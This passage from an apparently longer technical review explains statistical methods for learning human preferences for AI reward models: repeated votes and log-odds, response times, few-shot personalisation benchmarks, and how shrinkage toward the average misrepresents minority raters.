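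In general, two votes per person are not enough to find a population's average preference, measured in log-odds. Suppose that in one population 20 per cent of people choose A with probability 0.9 and 80 per cent with probability 0.4. In a second population, 20 per cent choose A with probability 0.1 and 80 per cent with probability 0.6. In both populations, A gets half of all votes, and 29 per cent of people choose A twice when they vote twice. But the average log-odds of choosing A are +0.12 in the first population and −0.12 in the second. A third vote distinguishes the two, because 19.7 per cent of people in the first choose A all three times, compared with 17.3 per cent in the second.

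Aiyer and Shao generalise this argument. If a person chooses A with probability p, the chance that they choose it three times in a row is p³, and the chance of any other pattern of three votes also depends only on p, p² and p³. Three votes per person can therefore reveal only the population averages of p, p² and p³, which statisticians call moments. If two populations have the same first three moments, no method can tell them apart using three votes per person. With k votes per person, the same is true of populations that share their first k moments.

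No finite combination of powers of p exactly equals the log-odds, so populations can match on any given number of moments and still differ in their average strength of preference. But each extra power allows a closer approximation to the log-odds, provided p stays away from 0 and 1, so the largest difference that can stay hidden shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each extra vote. Aiyer and Shao conclude that the number of repeats needed grows with log(1/gap), where the gap is the smallest difference in average utility between any two options. They prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, and give three methods that achieve it.

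A more obvious method, which does much worse, is to estimate each person's strength of preference separately, limit the estimates to the range that utilities can take, and average them. Limiting the range removes overestimates for people with extreme preferences but leaves the underestimates, and this bias shrinks slowly as people repeat their answers. The number of repeats needed grows at least as fast as 1/gap², so a gap ten times smaller requires at least a hundred times as many repeats, whereas the better methods need only a roughly fixed number of additional votes.

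One of the better methods needs only a constant number of repeats on average, however small the gap. It relies on an infinite sum:

log-odds of p = (p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …

Since p³ is the chance that a person's first three votes all go to A, each term can be estimated directly from the votes. A person adds 1 if their first vote is for A, another 1/2 if their second is too, another 1/3 if their third is, and so on until their first vote for B. Opening votes for B are scored the same way, but with a minus sign. Someone who votes A, A, B scores 1.5. Over many people, these scores would average to the right answer if nobody had to stop voting.

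No one can keep voting forever, so the method collects a random number of votes from each person, usually one or two and occasionally many. Later terms get extra weight to make up for how few people reach them. If half the people give a second vote, for instance, the terms based on second votes count double. Aiyer and Shao call this a Russian Roulette method, after an older technique for estimating infinite sums. In their simulations with five AI models, the average number of votes per person on the same pair stayed between 1 and 2.24 as the gap fell from 0.06 to 0.002.

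Although the average number of votes per person stays constant, a few people still have to vote many times, and that maximum grows with log(1/gap). It also rises steeply when people are very consistent, because it takes many votes to distinguish someone who chooses A 98 per cent of the time from someone who chooses it 90 per cent of the time. In population 2, the sum above stays negative until it includes its sixteenth term. For a gap of 0.01, Aiyer and Shao's error formula guarantees a good enough result with at most 18 votes per person when s is 1, but requires about 640 when s is 5. Another method might need fewer. The number of people required for the guarantee still grows with 1/gap², so repeated votes do not replace a large sample.

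The proofs also assume that the same person votes repeatedly on the same task and the same two options, and that each vote is independent. Arena's users averaged fewer than three votes each across all tasks. If asked to judge one pair of replies 18 times, they would probably get bored or repeat an answer they remembered rather than give 18 independent votes.

### Other information that can replace repeats

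Developers may be able to learn more from a single answer by asking each person to pick a favourite from three replies instead of two, as *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) proposes. Suppose half of a population gives short, medium and long replies scores of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 2 and 4. Votes between any two lengths then split evenly, just as they would if everyone were indifferent. But when people choose among all three, only 12 per cent pick the medium reply, compared with a third if everyone were indifferent.

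Chidambaram and colleagues show that, with unlimited people, one such choice from each can identify the whole distribution of preferences. This requires each person's score for a reply to be a weighted sum of the reply's known features, and the replies to vary enough in those features. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a model in which people's utilities follow a bell curve and liking one option can go together with liking another, but people must choose among three options because choices between two cannot identify that model. Choosing among three long replies gives more information than choosing between two, but it takes more reading.

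Another possibility is to record how long each choice takes. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard model from psychology in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it favours one of them by a fixed amount. A strong preference leads to that point sooner, so a fast choice suggests a strong preference. Someone who chooses option A 98 per cent of the time would take, on average, about half as long to decide as someone who chooses it 60 per cent of the time.

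Response times would distinguish the two populations in the table with one vote per person. In population 1, votes for A would take about 13 per cent longer on average than votes for B. In population 2, votes for A would take about 21 per cent less time than votes for B, because many come from A's strong supporters. Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and times together identify the average preference if everyone has the same threshold, even when the researcher doesn't know that threshold.

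The test used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The target was the average of the preferences fitted to each person separately. Each estimate used up to 5,000 choices without names attached, and its score was how closely its direction matched the target's, with 1 as a perfect match. The method using response times reached about 0.998, while the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit levelled off at about 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement was consistent but small, and the task was much simpler than comparing chatbot replies. If people differ in caution or reading speed, their response times will partly reflect those differences instead of their preferences. The paper discusses adjustments for both.

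An assumption can also replace extra data. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) assumes that preferences are symmetric, meaning that people are as likely to differ from the average by a given amount in one direction as in the other. The majority on any pair of options then favours the one with the higher average utility. The paper's method trains a reward model to rank as many winners above losers as possible, without trying to match the size of each majority. In tests on AI simulations of 200 people, built from survey answers and not required to have symmetric preferences, the method reduced disagreement with the true average preference from 12 to 8 per cent of pairs. It also did better than a method that sorted users into groups using the record of who gave which answer. According to the summary of the paper's 2026 conference version, it also predicted preferences more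 accurately on real human-feedback data.

Neither population in the table is symmetric, and the sign estimator would choose B in both, which is wrong for population 2. Aouad and colleagues give a similar example of how pooled training can fail. If 70 per cent of users gain 1 from a reply and 30 per cent lose 3, the average gain is −0.2, but the reply wins 53 per cent of the votes. A developer with one vote per person on such a pair could not check whether preferences are symmetric, because symmetry depends on the same hidden differences between people.

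Aouad and colleagues also cite earlier work in economics showing that single votes can identify the average without symmetry, provided that utility is a weighted sum of known features and the data include pairs of replies that barely differ. The Bradley–Terry curve is almost straight around 50 per cent, so for such pairs the vote share follows the average strength of preference. If the replies in the table differed only a tenth as much, A would win 49.1 per cent of votes in population 1 and 50.4 per cent in population 2, which is the right result in both. But distinguishing 50.4 per cent from an even split with reasonable confidence would take more than 40,000 votes, and the earlier work did not supply a practical method.

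### What one vote each can settle

None of these results prevents a simple majority count. One answer per person is enough to find out whether A or B would win a vote, and a second answer from the same person usually adds less than a first answer from someone new. Nash learning needs only the vote share for each pair, so it can also work with one answer per person. It may produce lower average utility, but that is a problem only if the goal is to maximise average utility.

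A "majority" can refer to votes cast on one occasion or to people's usual choices. In population 1, A wins 45 per cent of votes, although 70 per cent of people choose it more often than not. Single votes show how a ballot would turn out on the day, but not how many people usually choose A. The two counts agree if each person always gives the same answer.

Average log-odds may also be the wrong target, because they measure how consistently people choose, which may differ from how much the choice matters to them. Someone who always picks the reply with fewer typing errors would appear to have an extremely strong preference, even if they barely cared. Averaging strengths across people also assumes that the same consistency means the same strength in everyone, which is why Gölz and colleagues give everyone the same s. Shirali and colleagues use the average as their target, but they call the choice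 of how to combine preferences a social and policy question as well as a technical one.

In a majority count, a person who answers once has the same influence as anyone else who answers once, and a developer has no statistical reason to exclude them. Measuring strength of preference requires repeated answers or some other information, but not necessarily from everyone. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting single votes as usual and asking a smaller group to answer twice. If that group is a random sample, a developer can use its repeated answers to describe how people in the population differ without requiring a minimum number of answers from anyone, but not to learn what any one-time rater wants.

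## How many answers does it take to learn one person's preferences?

In published tests, personalised models needed between three and a few dozen answers from a newcomer to predict that person's choices better than a pooled model, and in some tests they never did. A few answers can be enough when a model has already learned from many other raters how tastes differ, and uses the newcomer's answers only to find out where that person falls. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, estimate that training a separate model for each person would take thousands of comparisons.

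### Shared features and personal weights

Three teams published nearly the same design at about the same time: Barreto and colleagues, Shenfeld and colleagues (PReF), and Bose, Xiong and colleagues (*LoRe*, 2025). In this design, described earlier, a reply's score for a person is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that person's weight for it.

During training, the model learns the features and the raters' weights together. The developer then freezes the features. When someone new arrives, the system shows them a few pairs of replies and fits only that person's weights.

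With the features frozen, fitting the weights through the Bradley–Terry formula is logistic regression, a well-understood problem in which the search can't get stuck on an inferior solution.

Two answers can narrow the possibilities a great deal. Suppose a woman prefers a reply with 2 units of brevity to one with 1 unit of warmth. If her choices contain no noise, twice her brevity weight must exceed her warmth weight. If she also prefers a reply with 2 units of warmth to one with 1 unit of brevity, twice her warmth weight must exceed her brevity weight. Together, the answers show that she likes both qualities and that neither weight is more than double the other. Real choices are noisy, so logistic regression treats these limits as probable, not certain. PReF also penalises large weights, which keeps one or two answers from producing an extreme estimate.

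The features have to be learned from data that record who gave each answer. Barreto and colleagues tried fitting personal weights to the 1,024 internal features of an ordinary pooled model. With ten answers from each newcomer, this predicted 62.9 per cent of choices, compared with 62.6 per cent for the pooled model alone. Accuracy with the same ten answers was 70.5 per cent when the features came from training that identified the raters. Training a model to predict the average apparently does little to preserve the information that separates one person from another.

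### Why the number of weights matters

Noise in a person's choices limits both how fast a system can learn from them and how accurately it can predict them. Suppose a man cares only about brevity, and picks the briefer of two replies 73 per cent of the time. A system that has seen one of his choices, and guesses that he will keep choosing the same way, will predict his next choice correctly 61 per cent of the time. If it follows the majority of five choices, it will be right 67 per cent of the time. More answers can't raise its accuracy above 73 per cent. If he picked the briefer reply 95 per cent of the time, a single answer would be enough for about 90 per cent accuracy.

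The number of weights matters because every answer has to help estimate all of them. In logistic regression, once answers comfortably outnumber weights, the average squared error in a predicted score difference is roughly

number of weights / (number of answers × p × (1 − p))

where p is the typical probability that the person picks a given reply. A person with six weights therefore has to give three times as many answers as a person with two for the same precision. The size of the shared model does not appear in the formula. The model that Barreto and colleagues used has about two billion parameters, but a newcomer's answers had to determine only 32 weights.

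Ten answers cannot determine 32 weights exactly, because many sets of weights fit them equally well. The result therefore depends partly on how the fitting method chooses among those sets. It can still predict well if the sets mostly give the same predictions for new replies. Fitting more than a short list of weights works poorly with so little data. When Barreto and colleagues also retrained a small neural network during adaptation, accuracy fell to 55 per cent with ten answers and was still only 57 per cent with 100.

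A larger shared model can also help by supplying better features. Shenfeld and colleagues found that accuracy rose with model size and the amount of training data. Adding features helped less. With 40 answers per newcomer, the gains levelled off after about six features, since each extra feature can describe people more finely but also leaves more to estimate from the same answers.

### A test with thirteen likes and dislikes

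Barreto and colleagues tested their design on simulated raters who either liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a reply, such as its length, its share of adverbs and how many of its words also appeared in the request. Each rater had a 70 per cent chance of liking each property and always chose the reply with the higher total score across the 13 properties. Sixty raters supplied the training data, and 500 others served as newcomers. The system was not given the 13 properties and had to learn its own features.

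The personalised model predicted 54.8 per cent of newcomers' choices after one answer, 58.9 per cent after five, 70.5 per cent after ten, 76.6 per cent after 30 and 79.0 per cent after 90. The pooled model predicted 62.6 per cent, which was better than the personalised model after five answers but worse than it after ten.

If a person either likes or dislikes each of 13 things, there are 8,192 possible combinations of preferences. Each comparison has only two outcomes, so identifying a person's exact combination would take 13 answers even with perfectly chosen questions. Predicting most of their choices takes fewer answers, which is why ten already help. These raters never contradicted themselves, so real people with equally varied tastes would probably need to give more answers.

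Learning newcomers' preferences from a few answers depended on earlier training with about 192,000 comparisons, or 3,200 for each of the 60 raters. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two general-purpose models from 2024 that lacked this training, did no better than chance when given ten of a newcomer's choices in their prompts. Barreto and colleagues suspect that the models applied their existing standard for a good reply instead of the newcomer's.

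### Tests with real people

Real people's answers are harder to obtain, and several teams have tried to learn more from each one. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to read a person's past choices, write a description of that person with a weighted list of criteria, and score replies against the list. On 131 users of the comparison website Arena, its accuracy was 59.8 per cent with one comparison from each person, 64.6 per cent with two, 72.7 per cent with three and 72.5 per cent with four. A pooled model trained on the same kind of data scored 67.2 per cent, so personalising from one or two comparisons made predictions worse.

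Zhang and colleagues suggest that it takes at least three choices to reveal a consistent pattern. The improvement from two to three is much larger than the uncertainty of about two points in each figure, but the levelling off at four may be due more to this method than to people. A system that fits numerical weights could keep improving beyond four.

Shenfeld and colleagues asked 28 volunteers to choose between two replies to each of 30 requests. PReF learned each volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices. In the other 15, one reply came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it adapted to the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 57 to 77. That interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent choices would give, probably because some volunteers benefited much more than others.

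Other methods differ in how they describe a person or use the answers. *PAL* (2024) gives each person an ideal point, which represents the reply that would suit them perfectly, and scores real replies by how close they are to it. The ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototypes learned from earlier raters. *FSPO* (2025) trains the language model itself to adapt its replies after reading a few of a person's comparisons, without using a separate reward model.

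Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, keep shared features and personal weights but also learn the starting weights. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, treats a known rater as a newcomer, adjusts the weights using a few of that rater's answers and tests them on the rest. It then changes the starting weights so that the next adjustment works better. After many rounds, a single adjustment is enough for a real newcomer. The method uses only two features, and adding more brought no noticeable improvement.

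The table shows results for people whose answers were not used to train the shared model. PRISM is a data set in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated replies during live conversations with language models. PersonalLLM is a set of simulated users. Most rows show the percentage of choices that a system predicted correctly. The rows marked "wins" show how often a judge or the user preferred a personalised reply to a generic one. Chance is 50 per cent in every row, and a dash means there is no single baseline figure.

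| Test | Users | Answers per newcomer | Personalised (%) | Non-personal baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barreto and colleagues, 13 likes and dislikes | Simulated | 5 / 10 / 30 | 58.9 / 70.5 / 76.6 | 62.6 |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, PReF | Simulated | 5 / 10 / 20 | 77 / 83 / 85 | – |
| PAL in the same test | Simulated | 5 / 10 / 20 | 56 / 59 / 61 | – |
| Bose and colleagues, LoRe on PersonalLLM | Simulated | 9 | 93.3 | 86.4 |
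| *FSPO*, two versions of one test | Simulated | 4 / 8 | 71–78 / 74–80 (wins) | 50 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Arena | Real | 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 | 59.8 / 64.6 / 72.7 / 72.5 | 67.2 |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, volunteers | Real | 15 | 67 (wins) | 50 |
| Bose and colleagues, LoRe on Reddit summaries | Real | 50 | 66.2 | 60.0 |
| Bose and colleagues, LoRe on PRISM | Real | about 4 | 71.0 | 61.0 |
| Cai and colleagues, LoRe on PRISM | Real | 3 to 4 | 63.1 | 64.2 |
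| Cai and colleagues, PAL on PRISM | Real | 3 to 4 | 61.4 | 64.2 |
| Cai and colleagues, Meta Reward Modeling on PRISM | Real | 3 to 4 | 65.2 | 64.2 |

The second and third rows call for some caution because Shenfeld and colleagues call the measure a win rate in one place and AUC-ROC in another. AUC-ROC is a score for how well a system separates preferred replies from rejected ones.

### Why the table gives no single threshold

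A high score may only mean that the task was easy. Each PersonalLLM comparison in the LoRe test pairs the best of eight replies with the worst, as judged by the simulated user, and the pooled model already gets 86 per cent of these comparisons right. LoRe gets 93 per cent right, a smaller improvement over the pooled model than it achieves on PRISM, where it scores 71 per cent.

The possible gain also depends on how much people disagree and how consistent each person is. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on three data sets in *When Personalization Meets Reality* and found that performance differed by up to 36 per cent where users strongly disagreed. On summaries of Reddit posts, the five most active annotators each matched the majority 81 to 87 per cent of the time, and nearly all the methods performed alike. Dong and colleagues doubt that people are more than 90 per cent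 consistent with themselves. If a pooled model already predicts 85 per cent of a person's choices and that person is 90 per cent consistent, more data can add at most five percentage points.

Two teams also got conflicting results from the same method. Bose and colleagues report that LoRe beat a pooled model by ten points on PRISM. Cai and colleagues used the same data and split the users in the same way, but found that LoRe scored one point lower than a pooled model. Each team averaged its results over 20 random splits of the users, so the conflict is unlikely to be due to chance.

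*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) reports a similar reversal for the simulated PersonalLLM users, with LoRe scoring 88.6 per cent on newcomers and the pooled model 90.5. PReF scored 94.4 per cent on the raters it had trained on but only 81.1 per cent on newcomers. Each team found that its own method performed best, and researchers may tune rival methods less carefully than their own. The evidence is therefore stronger for a small gain than for a large one when real people have given about four answers.

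The tests exclude many of the people who contribute the least data. Both PRISM comparisons dropped the roughly 14 per cent of participants who had fewer than six conversations. The Reddit tests dropped annotators with fewer than 50 answers and kept 40 people. Zhang and colleagues used Arena users whom earlier researchers had chosen partly because their preferences seemed suitable for personalisation. A result "from four answers" therefore usually describes people who gave more than four, some of which the researchers set aside for testing.

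The number also depends on which questions are asked. PReF needed 15 answers when it picked the most informative pairs, and more than 40 to do equally well with random pairs. Higashi's estimate of 10 to 20 judgments, mentioned earlier, is for a different task, rating things such as faces and photographs.

These figures are averages over many people, so they do not establish that a system predicts any one person well. Suppose a system correctly predicts 70 per cent of a woman's choices in the long run. If a developer checks it on 15 of her answers, the measured accuracy will typically be off by about 12 points. If she has given only four answers, the developer needs all of them to learn her preferences and has to trust, without checking, that what worked for other people will work for her.

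### Many raters for the features, several answers from each newcomer

Barreto and colleagues also worked out how the number of raters and the number of answers per rater affect training. They proved an upper bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error across the whole population. The bound depends on how much the error varies among one rater's answers and how much the average error varies from rater to rater. More answers from the same raters reduce the effect of only the first kind of variation, so some uncertainty would remain however many answers they gave. With more raters, the bound shrinks towards zero, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of their number.

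For a fixed total of answers, the bound is therefore lowest when every answer comes from a different rater. Suppose a developer can afford 6,000 answers, and the variance within a rater's answers is four times the variance between raters. The main part of the bound is then about 1.7 times as large with ten answers from each of 600 raters as with one answer from each of 6,000. With 100 answers from each of 60 raters, it is about 4.6 times as large.

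A developer still could not train shared features on 6,000 isolated answers. The bound describes how reliably a model's error can be estimated from the data, and, as the previous section showed, one answer per person is not enough to learn which preferences go together. To apply the bound to a model that adapts to newcomers, Barreto and colleagues treat the fitting of personal weights as part of the model, so each training answer needs several more from the same rater for the fitting. If fitting takes ten, 6,000 answers would cover about 545 people at 11 each. A developer would therefore do better to recruit many raters and ask each for only as many answers as the fitting requires.

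The experiments only partly support this advice. Accuracy on newcomers improved as Barreto and colleagues increased the number of raters from 20 to 100, but they kept the number of answers per rater about the same, so the total number of answers grew too. PReF also requires different people to judge the same pairs of replies. PRISM participants each had their own conversations, so Shenfeld and colleagues had to add judgements from AI models playing the part of users.

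A system can learn from ten thousand other raters that some people care about warmth and others about brevity, but it can learn how much weight a new person gives to each only from that person's own answers.

### When a few answers suffice

A few answers are enough only if the newcomer resembles some mixture of the people already in the data. In LoRe and PAL this limit is strict, because a person's mixture weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. If one PAL-style prototype has a brevity coefficient of 1 and another has a coefficient of 3, every mixture of them has a coefficient between 1 and 3. For a man who prefers long replies and has a coefficient of −1, the closest the system can get is 1, so it will keep predicting that he wants brief replies however many answers he gives.

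Barreto and colleagues allow negative weights, so their design could represent this man even if every earlier rater had preferred brevity to some degree. But it still needs a feature for whatever he cares about. If none of the raters' choices depended on whether a reply used British or American spelling, nothing in their data would have led the model to learn a feature for spelling. Without that feature, no weight can represent a newcomer's preference about spelling.

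Many of the tests with simulated users meet the condition by design. Barreto and colleagues' simulated newcomers combine the same 13 likes and dislikes as the raters, and every PersonalLLM user is a weighted mixture of the same ten reward models. In a harder test, Barreto and colleagues used eight publicly available reward models in place of people, training on seven and treating the eighth as the newcomer. With 50 answers, their method matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. But all eight reward models had learned from human preference data and tended to agree, so the newcomer was probably never very unusual.

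The experiment with 28 volunteers is more encouraging because the features PReF had learned entirely from simulated users captured real people's preferences well enough to improve on GPT-4o's replies. The simulated users' traits came from seven pairs of opposites, such as preferring long or short replies, so the volunteers may have had other preferences that the features missed.

A person whose preferences resemble a mixture of other people's may not closely resemble any one of them. Dong and colleagues found that giving newcomers the reward model of the most similar existing user worked only slightly better than using the pooled model. With 30 to 300 answers from each newcomer, a method that had learned from many people how to generalise from examples came close to the accuracy of individual models trained on the full data. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that scoring replies using the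 preferences of eight similar users gave 66.9 per cent accuracy on the Arena data, compared with 72.7 per cent using three of the person's own choices.

A person's first few answers may not reveal whether the system has features for what that person cares about. If someone chooses replies by their spelling and the system has no feature for spelling, their choices look much like random ones, and ten answers are too few to tell the two apart.

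## What happens to a few answers when they are pulled toward the average?

A system that has only a few of a person's answers can supplement them with other people's answers. The usual method is shrinkage, which moves the estimate for one person toward the population average, and moves it further the less data that person has given. Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate overall, but it also pulls the estimates for people with unusual views toward the majority view, sometimes so far that they show the opposite of a person's actual position on a question.

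### How much weight a person's own answers get

Suppose a developer shows people pairs of replies, one thorough and one brief, and asks them to mark their preference on a slider. A positive number means they prefer the thorough reply, and a negative number means they prefer the brief one. Each person's true score is the average they would give over an unlimited number of pairs. True scores follow a bell curve with an average of +1 and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 2. A single answer typically misses the person's true score by about 6.3, because it depends on the particular pair and the person's mood. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the variance between people is 4 and the noise variance is 40.

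The developer estimates a person's true score by mixing two numbers:

estimate = w × (average of the person's own answers) + (1 − w) × (population average)

Either number can mislead. After n answers, the noise in the person's own average has a variance of 40/n. The population average contains almost no noise, but it misses each person by however much they differ from it, which gives a variance of 4. Averaged over everyone, the squared error of the mixture is

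w² × 40/n + (1 − w)² × 4

Raising w increases the first part and reduces the second. The sum is smallest when w × 40/n equals (1 − w) × 4, which gives w = n/(n + 10). The general rule is

weight on the person's own answers = n/(n + k), where k = noise variance / variance between people

This k is the half-weight number, the number of answers at which the person's own data and the population average count equally. If k is 10, the person's data get a weight of 9 per cent after one answer, a third after five and three quarters after 30.

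The same rule works for ordinary comparisons if each choice of A counts as 1 and each choice of B as 0. k depends on the question. If people's chances of choosing A are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, k is only 2. If they cluster around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of ten points, k is 24. The more alike people are, the more answers it takes to move one person's estimate far from the average.

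Using a single k also assumes that everyone's answers are equally noisy. In data that Higashi analysed, participants arranged faces on a screen by how similar the pictured people's personalities seemed. Learning personal weights improved predictions more than twice as much for the most consistent quarter of participants as for the least consistent quarter. A consistent person's five answers should get more weight than an erratic person's, but it is hard to tell from only five answers whether someone is consistent.

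### A dissenter with five answers

A woman whose true score is −2 clearly prefers brief replies. After five answers, her expected estimate is a third of −2 plus two thirds of +1, which is 0. On average, the system would treat her as having no preference.

In general, a dissenter's expected estimate reaches their own side of zero only when

n > k × population average / distance of the dissenter's true score from zero

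Someone at −2 would need more than five answers, someone at −0.5 more than 20, and someone at −0.1 more than 100. Mild dissenters need the most answers, even though they are closest to the population average.

| Answers | Weight on own answers | Expected estimate at −2 | Chance that the estimate at −2 is below zero | Expected estimate at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | +0.73 | 10% | +0.86 |
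| 5 | 33% | 0 | 50% | +0.50 |
| 10 | 50% | −0.50 | 69% | +0.25 |
| 20 | 67% | −1.00 | 86% | 0 |
| 30 | 75% | −1.25 | 93% | −0.13 |

With five answers, shrinking the woman's average still reduces the expected squared error of her estimated score from 8 to 4.9. But it also reduces the chance that the estimate falls on the correct side of zero, from 76 per cent to 50 per cent. Shrinkage therefore helps her if the developer wants to know how strong her preference is, but not if the developer wants to know which reply she prefers.

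### Lower total error, but not for everyone

The derivation above assumes that the developer knows the population average and k, but shrinkage can work without that knowledge. Charles Stein proved in the mid-1950s that using each average's own data alone is not the best method for estimating three or more averages at once from normally distributed data. In 1961, Willard James and Stein published a formula that does better. It uses the spread of the data to set how far to shrink, and its expected total squared error is lower whatever the true averages are. If the formula shrinks toward the overall average of the data instead of a fixed point, there must be at least four averages to estimate.

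The result is known as Stein's paradox, and Scientific American's *Stein's Paradox in Statistics* (1977) brought it to general readers. It is paradoxical because the quantities can be unrelated. *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, by Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, discusses an example that combines the batting averages of 18 baseball players with the share of foreign cars in Chicago. Shrinking all 19 numbers toward their common average still lowers the expected total error. Lower total error therefore doesn't show that the people in a data set resemble one another, although the improvement is larger when they do.

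The baseball part of the example comes from *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975), which used the batting averages of 18 major-league players after 45 turns at bat in 1970 to predict their averages for the rest of the season. On the scale used in the paper, the total squared error was 17.56 for the players' own early averages and 5.01 for the shrunken ones. Shrinkage gave a better prediction for 15 of the 18 players. One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, who was included because he was an unusually good hitter. He hit .400 in the early games and .346 afterward, and shrinkage predicted .290, which was slightly further off than his own early average.

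In a simulation from the textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, shrinkage caused a bigger loss of accuracy for an unusual case. The simulation used ten quantities, nine between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4. Over 1,000 trials, shrinkage reduced the average total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates of all nine ordinary quantities, but it raised the tenth's average squared error from 1.08 to 2.04. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a lower expected error only for the total.

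In the slider example, with five answers each, shrinkage increases the expected squared error only for people more than 4 points from the average (below −3 or above +5), who make up about 5 per cent of the population. Averaged across everyone, shrinkage cuts that error from 8 to 2.7.

One compromise is to limit how far shrinkage can move anyone's estimate. If Clemente's estimate may differ from his early average by at most one standard error, the typical size of the noise in that average, the prediction becomes .334. According to the textbook chapter, this limit gives up only about 10 per cent of the total improvement in the baseball example. It mainly protects people whose few answers are extreme. It does little for the woman at −2 with five answers, because shrinkage moves her estimate by 2 points on average, less than the standard error of 2.8.

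Efron and Morris also applied shrinkage to data of unequal quality, which is closer to the case of raters who give different numbers of answers. They used blood tests from 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador to estimate how common toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, was in each city. The city with the highest measured rate, 29 per cent above what its age structure would predict, also had the least precise measurement. Shrinkage reduced its excess to 3.5 per cent, and it dropped from first place to twelfth. The second city had a measured excess of 21 per cent but much better data, and shrinkage reduced its excess only to 19 per cent. If a person gives only a few strongly worded answers, shrinkage likewise pulls them most of the way to the average, because they might be noise, even though they might also reflect an extreme view.

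### How insurers handled the same problem

Insurers had faced this problem decades before Stein. An employer with few accident claims might have a safe workplace or might have been lucky. *Limited fluctuation credibility theory*, a textbook account, traces the first attempt to solve the problem to a 1914 paper by Mowbray on insurance for injured workers. As *Credibility and Bonus-Malus* explains, Mowbray wanted to separate large employers, whose own records were reliable enough to set their premiums, from small ones, which needed rates based on outside data.

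Actuaries call a record that can stand alone "fully credible". *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* gives a typical requirement: the number of claims should fall within 5 per cent of its expected value at least 90 per cent of the time. A normally distributed number stays within 1.645 standard deviations of its average 90 per cent of the time, so the standard is (1.645/0.05)², or about 1,082 claims. Actuaries choose the 5 and the 90 partly by judgement, and changing 90 per cent to 95 would raise the standard to 1,537 claims.

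The same requirement can apply to comparisons. If a person would choose A half the time in the long run, 1,082 answers would be enough for their observed share to fall between 47.5 and 52.5 per cent nine times out of ten. Hardly any rater gives that many. But a person's record has to meet this standard only if it is used on its own, and a much shorter record can still be useful.

Actuaries gave shorter records partial weight, equal to the square root of the ratio of the number of claims to the full standard. A record of 270 claims, about a quarter of the 1,082-claim standard, gets a weight of one half. The square root keeps random variation in the final estimate at the level allowed for a fully credible record, but doesn't necessarily make the estimate as accurate as possible.

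Hans Bühlmann's 1967 formula, which is the same n/(n + k), is designed for accuracy. It never gives a record a weight of exactly 1, because the average of similar customers always contains a little extra information. Mahler (1986), in *An Actuarial Note on Credibility Parameters*, compared it with the square-root rule and found that the two usually give similar results when the full-credibility standard is about eight times k. In the slider example, that standard would be 80 answers, and the square-root rule would give five answers a weight of 25 per cent, compared with 33 per cent under Bühlmann's formula.

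### Counting heads

Developers may want to know how many people are on each side of zero, as well as how close each estimate comes to one person's true score. The count could help them choose a default reply length, for example. In the slider population, 30.9 per cent of people have true scores below zero. The table shows how many appear to be below zero when everyone gives the same number of answers.

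| Answers each | Truly below zero | Own average below zero | Shrunken estimate below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 44.0% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 30.9% | 38.6% | 19.3% |
| 10 | 30.9% | 36.2% | 24.0% |
| 30 | 30.9% | 33.3% | 28.2% |

People's own averages overstate the minority because noise moves more people across zero from the larger side than from the smaller one. Shrinkage understates it. After one answer, an estimate falls below zero only if the answer was below −10. If 1,000 people answered once each, about 309 would prefer brief replies, but only about 49 would appear to.

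Shrinkage pulls people's estimates toward the average from both sides, so the estimates still average +1 however few answers people give. A developer who checked only the average would not notice the shrinkage.

Shrinkage also spreads individual mistakes unevenly. There are fewer in total, but most of them affect the minority. Suppose a system gives brief replies to everyone whose estimate is below zero. With five answers from each person, shrunken estimates lead it to choose wrongly for about 25 per cent of people, compared with 29 per cent if it used each person's own average. But it chooses wrongly for about 60 per cent of the minority who prefer brief replies and only 10 per cent of those who prefer thorough ones. With their own averages, the figures would be 34 and 26 per cent.

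Shrinkage makes the majority look larger in a bell-shaped population, but in a lopsided one it can make the minority look like the majority. Suppose 60 per cent of people have a true score of −0.63, a mild preference for brief replies, and 40 per cent have a score of +3.45. The population average is still +1, the spread is still 2 and k is still 10. With five answers each, only about 20 per cent of the shrunken estimates fall below zero.

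Even the estimated average can be wrong if people who answer little have different views from people who answer a lot. Suppose half the population gives 30 answers each and has an average true score of +2, while the other half gives one answer each and has an average of 0, so the true overall average is +1. Shrinking everyone toward +1 gives the first half an average estimate of 1.75 and the second half 0.91, which raises the estimated overall average to 1.33. If the developer calculates the target by pooling all the answers, the target is 1.94 and the estimated overall average becomes 1.87. Pulling each half toward its own average would avoid this error.

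### Counting probabilities instead of estimates

Counting how many people's estimates fall on each side goes wrong because it treats each estimate as certain. A person with an estimate of +0.2 after one answer counts as a full vote for thorough replies, although the developer has almost no idea whether that person prefers them.

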